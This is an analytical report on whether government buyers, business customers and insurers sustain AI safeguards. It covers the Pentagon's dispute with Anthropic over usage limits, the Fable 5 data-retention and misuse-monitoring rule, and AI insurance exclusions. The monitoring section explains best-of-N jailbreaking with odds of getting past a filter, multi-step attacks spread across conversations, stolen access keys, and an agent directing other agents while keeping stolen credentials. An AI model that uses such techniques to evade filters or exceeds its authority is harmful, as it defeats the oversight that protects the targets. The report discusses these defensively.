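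- its policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, the types of answers that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. M-26-04 doesn't require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or any other outside check.

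The card overlaps with safety work because it describes a model's risks and what the developer did about them. But the largest developers already publish such cards for their main models, so the rule requires little extra work from them and probably changes little.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies share. In March 2026 it drafted a standard AI clause that would stop suppliers from training models on government data and let agencies use AI for any lawful purpose. The lawful-purpose provision would limit suppliers' freedom to prohibit uses they consider dangerous.

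| Requirement | What it covers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Testing and monitoring of high-impact AI | Safety |
| M-25-22 | Data ownership, competition and other contract terms | Value for money and privacy |
| FedRAMP | Controls on cloud services | Security |
| M-26-04 | Truthful, non-partisan answers and documents about the model | Accuracy and political neutrality |
| GSA's draft clause | Use of government data and any lawful use of the AI | Privacy and government control |

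### Whether agencies enforce the rules

Under M-26-04, agencies should make the memorandum's terms a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) made the rules mandatory in its purchasing in May, about two months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

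Lawfare, a website about law and national security, criticises OMB for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, but the second goes too far, because OMB says agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

Enforcement is also harder when an agency buys through a reseller. OMB accepts that the reseller may be able to provide only the information the developer is willing to share. There appears to be no public case of an agency ending a contract because a model gave biased or untruthful answers.

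### One dollar per agency

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI to federal agencies for $1 per agency. Google and xAI soon offered theirs for less than 50 cents. At the list price of $20 a month for a Claude Enterprise seat, an agency would pay $12 million a year to cover 50,000 employees, before usage charges.

These prices are too low to fund assurance. If an auditor costs $3,000 a day, $100 pays for about 16 minutes of work. The developers presumably hoped that agencies would come to rely on their products and later pay full price. Until then, investors and other customers cover the cost of meeting federal requirements.

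In February 2026, about six months after Anthropic announced its agreement with GSA, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies.

Some federal sales do pay for controls. OpenAI, for example, charges 10% more for FedRAMP service. If maintaining FedRAMP authorisation cost a developer $2 million a year, it would need $20 million in annual sales, before a surcharge of that size, to recover the cost. A developer with only a few small agencies as customers would lose money on the authorisation.

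The Pentagon also signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026. The agreement was for introducing AI across the department, not for safety research. Anthropic has since given national security customers some free help, using its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical software.

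### The limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later developed Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The company allowed agencies more uses than ordinary customers, including analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

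These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it couldn't see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The limits therefore cost almost nothing to provide, and they worked only if the Pentagon followed them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a practical reason for each limit. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also said existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

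In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

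### The designation and the revenue at stake

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth said no company that did business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

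Eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, issued orders to stop using Claude. A company that used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model, although it had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic told the California court that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected customers would fall by 50–100%. Anthropic had a reason to make these estimates large, but the government offered no evidence against them.

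"Multiple billions" means a loss of at least $2 billion. At a hypothetical 50% margin, Anthropic would have given up at least $1 billion in profit to keep two limits that cost it almost nothing to provide. Keeping them would have made commercial sense only if other buyers, worth more than $2 billion a year, would have left had Anthropic dropped the limits. No such buyers appear in the court record. The company's mission is a better explanation than customer demand for why it held out, though Amodei may also have expected the government to back down.

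The actual loss has probably been much smaller. A judge suspended the ban within a month, and the government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had since increased. Still, the threat showed other suppliers what they might lose by refusing, and Anthropic's prospectus also mentions this political risk.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, that it filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. One went to that court and the other to Judge Rita Lin in the Northern District of California. This report's account of the appeals court's ruling draws on *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI disputes.

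| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Reason for excluding Anthropic | Mainly its public criticism | Its refusal to accept a contract term |
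| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Urgency justified it, and any error did no harm |

Much of the disagreement comes from the two laws' different definitions. The older law's definition refers to an adversary, who has to be hostile, but under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, Anthropic's motives don't matter. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law.

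The judges also looked at different technical risks. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin rejected this because deployed models don't change and Anthropic can't reach them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned about later versions, because Anthropic shapes each new model through training and the Pentagon can't use an old one forever.

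Both points can be true, but every developer trains new versions, so the majority's argument would apply to any supplier the Pentagon stopped trusting. Testing could also reduce the risk. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why these tests wouldn't find hidden changes in behaviour.

At the hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

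A federal court ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and ban it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In another court, Judge Lin ruled against the wider boycott, which would have required contractors to drop Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude.

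On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

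### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objects to a supplier having a say in that decision. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, but a commander under attack can't wait for a reply.

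Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

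AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. In its view, a company can refuse military business, but once its product is embedded in military systems, it can't keep a veto over lawful operations. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a president but have no control over Anthropic's board.

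The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so. It doesn't explain why the agency that supervises housing finance had to stop using Claude. It also fits poorly with the government's later conduct. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos while the government was still defending the designation in court.

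Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a contractual ban gives little protection if nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether the Pentagon is complying. The ban would mainly give officials and lawyers inside the department a reason to object. That may still be more protection than "all lawful uses" would offer where the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do.

### What rival developers accepted

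Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. It tied these limits largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keep employees with security clearance involved. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

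The two approaches protect against different failures. Software controlled by the developer might detect a forbidden use, which Anthropic's contract could not do. A limit based on current law weakens if the government changes the law or interprets it to allow more. Outsiders can't easily tell which approach works better, because the systems and their uses are classified. Amodei was also judging a competitor that had just won the work Anthropic was losing.

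The Pentagon could drop Anthropic without giving up AI. As of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department was also introducing other developers' models, tuned for military use. If every major developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, Hegseth would have had much less leverage.

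### Paying for some safeguards and penalising others

The Pentagon rewarded Anthropic for its security but punished it for restricting how its models could be used. FedRAMP approval and a Top Secret clearance helped Anthropic win defence work, which gave it a commercial reason to maintain the controls behind them. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons put that same revenue at risk, so pressure from the Pentagon gave it a reason to spend less on those limits or remove them, even though they cost little to maintain.

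A government buyer can also object to a safeguard without trying to punish anyone. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to adapt the service to public health work. Adjusting a filter for one customer needn't weaken it for everyone else.

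Whether the Pentagon penalised the limits themselves depends partly on which court is right. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic lost its place for refusing a contract term. If that is correct, the Pentagon directly punished Anthropic for keeping a safeguard. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had praised Anthropic for two years while the limits were in force and turned against it after the dispute became public. If Lin is right, a company that kept the dispute private might have avoided the designation. But it would probably still have lost the contract, because Hegseth had already ordered officials to put the new wording into every AI contract.

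This kind of demand doesn't depend much on the economy. An agency could have a generous AI budget and still tell suppliers to remove a safeguard after a change of minister or president. A developer that relies on government revenue to sustain a safeguard is therefore at risk from elections as well as recessions.

### A shared form for American cities

Some local governments ask more directly for evidence of how AI performs when they buy it. San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 with other public agencies that wanted to buy AI responsibly. The coalition's AI FactSheet is a standard form on which suppliers describe a system's purpose, training data, test results and the conditions in which it performs badly.

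The form would help a city that was considering software to translate emergency calls. The city could use it to ask for the error rate in Vietnamese as well as Spanish, and to find out whether background noise made the errors worse. The minimum documents under M-26-04 might include only a general description of the underlying model. The city would still have to test the software on its own calls, because the supplier fills in the form.

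Sharing a form also gives small buyers more influence. A supplier may not find it worthwhile to answer 20 questions about its product for one small town, but it can send the same answers to every town that uses the form.

San José publishes some of what it learns about the AI systems it reviews, and the coalition offers a model contract that can make a supplier's promises binding. Cities can use these measures to enforce their requirements, but there appears to be no public record of a city cancelling a contract because a supplier gave false answers on the form.

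## Business customers' resistance to misuse monitoring of Claude Fable 5

In 2026, business customers as well as the Pentagon objected to Anthropic safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it required every customer to let it store requests and answers for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. Many banks, hospitals and law firms relied on zero data retention, and the new rule overrode their contracts. By September, Anthropic had agreed to let these customers store the data themselves.

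### The 30-day rule

Fable 5 was the strongest model Anthropic had put on general sale. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, but adds safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the data retention rule covered both models on every platform that offered them.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned them that using Fable 5 would void their agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. They could keep zero data retention on older Claude models. Ordinary subscribers and most business customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

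Anthropic limited what its staff could do with the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation only if software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. They couldn't copy or download it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they viewed it. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was investigating a case or was legally required to keep it. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

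### Why detecting misuse requires stored records

A filter that checks each request and then discards it can stop an openly harmful request but miss an attack in which every step looks harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from the company's own security team, so the pattern appears only when software compares the two conversations.

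Records also expose repeated attempts. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one works. Suppose a filter blocks each version 99% of the time and the attempts are independent. After 200 attempts:

Chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With stored records, the developer could notice dozens of nearly identical blocked requests and suspend the account before one succeeded.

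Attackers can also steal the access keys that connect a company's software to Claude. Each request they send may look ordinary, but a sudden change in the number, timing or subject of requests can reveal the theft. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen keys against the customer's own systems and data, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

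*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger operation, against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case comes from Anthropic's September threat report (Anthropic, 2026). The report's cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they don't show how often people attempt such attacks with Fable 5.

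Stored records also let a developer look for misuse after a filter has failed. For eleven months, a fault kept Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology from running on the accounts of about 50,000 contractors who supplied feedback on its models. The fault also switched off the log of suspicious requests. Anthropic could still search for misuse because it had kept transcripts, and ai.rud.is reports that it found no concerning misuse.

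Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without justifying the 30-day period.

### Why banks, hospitals and law firms objected

Anthropic became one more supplier holding sensitive data. A bank that accepted this might have to notify its own customers, change its contracts with them and check that Anthropic's storage met the bank's internal rules. Many regulated companies also have to control who sees material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to see it, but an Anthropic reviewer doesn't. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to Anthropic doing the review, not to review itself.

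A court can also demand data that a company has stored. In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never stored their data. Strict rules for Anthropic's reviewers couldn't protect a law firm's stored data from such an order.

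GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't forbid a supplier to store personal data for 30 days, although a bank would need a suitable contract and a lawful reason. The objection that storing the data would violate GDPR, reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), therefore went too far.

A company could also lose control of its data without buying Fable 5. Forrester warned that any software supplier could switch to the model overnight. A hospital that refused Fable 5 might still have had patient details stored because its scheduling software supplier had adopted the model.

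### Evidence of lost sales

There appears to be no public figure for how much revenue Anthropic lost because of the rule. In the best-known case, Microsoft was reportedly limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Reuters relayed this on 10 June from a report by The Verge, which was based on unnamed sources. Microsoft steered employees towards its own alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Microsoft sells AI tools that compete with Claude, so waiting was easier for it than for most customers.

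*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but doesn't say how many. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic itself called the rule essential but said it posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". This is better evidence than the reports of unnamed businesses, since a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to invent a threat to its sales.

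Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That was the first full quarter under the rule, but customers were also complaining about the cost of AI, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the rule's effect.

Anthropic probably lost less than the value of the Fable 5 contracts that customers turned down. For example, if a bank spent $10 million a year on an older Claude model and would have spent $15 million after moving to Fable 5, its refusal cost Anthropic $5 million a year. Anthropic would have lost the other $10 million only if the bank had moved to a competitor.

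### OpenAI's offer in August

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative for these customers called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems search for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the content. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

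OpenAI's promise has exceptions. Under its published developer terms, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero data retention on particular models after written notice. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may store the content its filters flag and have staff read it.

One day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. The timing suggests that competition mattered, but according to Help Net Security, large banks had already spent months working with Anthropic on a new design, so Anthropic had probably started before OpenAI made its offer public.

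### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Wells Fargo's head of information security said the design gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". These were large buyers that chose to take part, so their approval doesn't show what smaller customers want.

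A customer that uses all the options would go through these steps:

1. It sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and rules about who can read the data.
2. Claude's requests and answers go into that storage. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or a stolen key.
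4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no requests or answers.
5. The customer's security staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

Although Anthropic calls this zero data retention, the customer still stores the data, and software still has to read it to find misuse.

The next table compares the arrangements for a customer that buys Fable directly from Anthropic.

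| | 30-day rule | Temporary zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic | Nobody, for monitoring | Customer |
| Search across requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who reviews alerts first | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Nobody, for patterns across requests | Customer's staff |
| Who pays for storage | Anthropic | No storage to pay for | Customer |

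On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, by contrast, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its environment, according to Pogorelec.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, whereas cloud companies put a list price on many of their misuse filters. The customer pays its cloud company to store, read, write and transfer the data. Suppose a bank sends Fable 5 nine billion tokens a month and receives one billion. At the launch prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens, and a hypothetical storage price of $0.03 per gigabyte:

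- Model bill = 9,000 × $10 + 1,000 × $50 = $140,000 a month
- Storage bill = 10 billion tokens × 4 characters ≈ 40 gigabytes × $0.03 = $1.20 a month

Reading and transferring the data would add to the second bill, but staff time would cost far more. If the bank received ten alerts a week and each took three hours to investigate at $100 an hour, it would spend about $13,000 a month. In a bad year, managers would be tempted to cut those hours, leaving fewer people to read the alerts the software kept producing.

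### The rollout and the temporary exemption

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system did not enter public beta until late November. Customers could use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry.

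The 30-day rule is still in place, despite the headline of Willing's article. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives 30 days as the default minimum for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Since September, however, eligible customers have been able to use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic extended this exemption to Fable 5.2, which it released in November. It calls the exemption temporary and can withdraw it, but has given no end date.

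Under the exemption, Anthropic's filters still check each request in real time, but Anthropic no longer searches for patterns across eligible customers' requests. Anthropic had called that search essential in mid-August. It offered the exemption less than three weeks later, and the replacement entered public beta nearly 12 weeks after that.

### Whether customers strengthened or weakened the safeguard

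Customers can reasonably claim to have improved the monitoring. Before June, Anthropic could check requests from customers with zero data retention only one at a time. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, software can search across their requests in a way that banks will accept. A safeguard does not cover customers who switch to older models or a competitor to avoid it.

The customer's staff may also judge an alert better than Anthropic could. If Claude searches a bank's network for weaknesses at 3 a.m., the bank knows whether it ordered a security test that night. The bank would also be the victim if someone had stolen its key, so it has a strong reason to investigate.

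That reason is weaker when the victim is someone else. If an employee uses the bank's account to attack another company, the bank may prefer to handle the matter quietly. A business planning an attack would ignore the alert. OpenAI's design deals with this more clearly, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert. In Anthropic's announcement, alerts go directly to the customer, and there is no explanation of when Anthropic would learn that a customer had ignored one. Anthropic does say that its systems for enforcing its rules still apply during the temporary exemption.

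Moving the data may also make some attacks harder to find. A criminal with keys stolen from five companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic says its system works across accounts, but it doesn't say whether the system can connect accounts belonging to different customers.

Reports also conflict on how long customers must keep the data. The Stack reports that customers can follow their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement remains. If a customer could delete everything after a day, the software would have very little to search.

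The commercial case for monitoring is weaker than the case for letting customers control their data. Suppose regulated customers would bring Anthropic another $200 million a year if it stopped storing their data, which is $100 million in profit at a 50% margin. Anthropic could earn that profit with either Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or permanent zero data retention, but suppose the safeguards would cost an extra $20 million a year. Customer demand would justify that spending only if customers worth at least $40 million a year in revenue also insisted on monitoring.

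Some business customers would probably accept misuse monitoring of Claude Fable 5, because they want protection from stolen keys and from agents that exceed their instructions. Anthropic says its customers asked for help with monitoring agents. The company more likely kept monitoring for attacks on outsiders because of its mission and its fear of being blamed than because of customer demand.

On balance, the permanent system looks better than what these customers had before June, but the temporary exemption looks worse than what Anthropic had in July. The damage from the exemption may be small, since Anthropic chooses who is eligible and large banks are unlikely attackers, though a thief could still steal a bank's key.

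### Evidence that would decide the question

Outside testers could check whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works as well as the 30-day rule by running the same 100 simulated attacks under each, and under the temporary exemption. If the 30-day rule and the new system each stopped 80 attacks, customers would have gained privacy without losing safety. If the new system detected 80 but customers acted in time on only 50, moving the first review to them would have weakened the safeguard. As of September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design.

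Anthropic could also publish how much Fable traffic the exemption covers, how quickly customers open their alerts, and what happens when they don't. Publishing this would not reveal anything about any customer's conversations.

The best evidence of demand would come from offering eligible customers a choice between permanent zero data retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the same price. If most chose the monitoring, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to maintain it. If most went without it, the monitoring would depend on Anthropic's willingness to insist on it even when a competitor didn't.

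## AI insurance: exclusions, new policies and the AIUC-1 certificate

An insurer has a stronger reason than a certifier to check that safeguards work, because it loses money when they fail. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while others sell separate cover for it.

### How underwriting could sustain a safeguard

An insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) suggests that insurers could require audits of a model, outside certificates, reports of problems and limits on how a company uses AI. An insurer can also charge less to companies with better safeguards. A company's customers may also insist that it has insurance. For example, a bank might refuse to sign a contract with any AI supplier that has less than $5 million of cover.

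A discount is usually the weakest of these incentives. Suppose a company sells a customer service agent that can issue refunds, and its insurer sees a 2% chance each year of a $1.5 million claim. Having employees approve large refunds would cost the company $60,000 a year and halve that chance:

Fall in expected claims = (2% − 1%) × $1.5m = $15,000

The insurer would lose money on the change if it cut the premium by more than $15,000. Even with a $15,000 discount, the company would still be $45,000 short, so the control pays for itself only if being insured also wins business worth at least $45,000 in profit, or $90,000 in sales at a 50% margin. The company would need less if the control also prevented losses that the policy doesn't cover.

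An insurer can have a much larger effect by refusing to offer cover without the control. Suppose the premium is $25,000 after the discount, so the policy and the control cost $85,000 together. If customers who insist on insurance bring in $300,000 a year, or $150,000 in profit, the company should pay for both. But if a recession halved those sales, the profit would fall to $75,000. The company would then save money by giving up the customers, the policy and the control, unless the insurer lowered its price.

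Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer checks the company's safeguards well enough to outweigh this effect.

### The exclusions available since January 2026

Until recently, most business liability policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI accidents they hadn't priced into their premiums. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the data company Verisk introduced three optional AI exclusions through its Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most US liability insurers build on. This ISO is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001.

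| Form | Part of the cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel. A company whose chatbot defamed someone could lose its cover under either of the first two forms, but only CG 40 47 would also remove cover if the chatbot's advice hurt a customer.

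The words "arising out of" could cause many disputes. CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as a trained model that can create content such as text, images or code. If an engineer used a chatbot to draft assembly instructions and corrected them, and a customer was later injured, the insurer might argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the employer would reply that a person had approved every word.

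The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of employee benefit plans. The exclusion removes coverage for claims about a company's use or development of AI and about its AI policies and procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). If shareholders sued directors for neglecting AI safeguards, the directors could have to pay their own lawyers, and that risk might make them more interested in those safeguards.

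AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit AI claims, according to S&P Global, which cites the Financial Times. These requests may not involve Verisk's forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were filing to use the three forms. But a filing only allows an insurer to use the exclusion, and the insurer can then add it to every policy, a few risky ones or none.

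Nobody seems to know how often insurers use the forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, said he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin expects rapid adoption of some kind of AI exclusion in most types of policy, but she points out that strict exclusions could drive customers to competitors. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge for it.

Brokers have lobbied against broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a financial interest here because it earns money by finding cover for its clients, but Doyle's point about claims is a fair challenge to insurers, who are excluding losses for which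 they have received few claims.

AI-related lawsuits seem to be growing faster than claims on insurers. The broker Gallagher counted 137% more of these lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Insurance Journal. Many were about patents or copyright, which a general liability policy may not cover.

Excluding AI accidents from a policy does not directly fund safeguards, because an insurer that doesn't pay for these accidents has no reason to reward a company for preventing them. The company bears the loss itself, which gives it more reason to be careful, although a small company that would go bankrupt after a large accident has little financial reason to keep the accident from being even larger. Exclusions help sustain safeguards mainly if they push companies to buy separate AI policies from insurers that check their safeguards.

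### What the new policies cover

The table shows some of the AI policies that insurers and start-ups have announced. Details of the first four come mainly from Jia and colleagues.

| Seller | Main losses covered | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Financial losses when an AI model performs badly | Experts examine the model, and its error rate affects the price |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from errors, false answers and breaches of regulations | Two syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back the policy |
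| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, use of material without permission, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | An addition to a cyber policy, mainly for companies that develop their own models |
| PICC (China) | Claims that AI content infringed someone's copyright, image or reputation | A pilot, which pays only after someone makes a formal claim |
| Cowbell (US) | A business's own losses and claims against it after an "AI incident" | For small and medium businesses from 1 January 2027 |
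| AIUC (US) | False answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice by AI agents | Up to $50 million, linked to the AIUC-1 certificate |

The table omits premiums because none of these sellers appears to publish them. Only AIUC gives a coverage limit, $50 million, which is the company's own claim, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Other start-ups are entering the market, including Testudo, which S&P Global profiles, and Harbor. Harbor raised $10 million to combine insurance with live measurement of agents' risks, according to Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents*.

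Munich Re's policy has the clearest link between safety work and price, because a company that reduces its model's error rate should pay less. The insurer can also pay for some losses as soon as the model fails, without waiting for a lawsuit. For example, if a firm guaranteed that its software would read 95% of invoices correctly, the insurer could pay when measured accuracy fell below 90%. Like an uptime guarantee, such a policy rewards reliability but does little to prevent misuse.

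Cowbell's definition of an AI incident is much wider. It includes an agent that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, leaks data or gives unsafe answers. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy may pay to:

- investigate the incident and isolate the agent
- correct false answers and notify the people who received them
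- replace money the agent sent to the wrong place
- cover the bill when an agent gets stuck in a loop or a thief uses stolen access keys
- defend and settle claims for discrimination, copyright infringement or injury.

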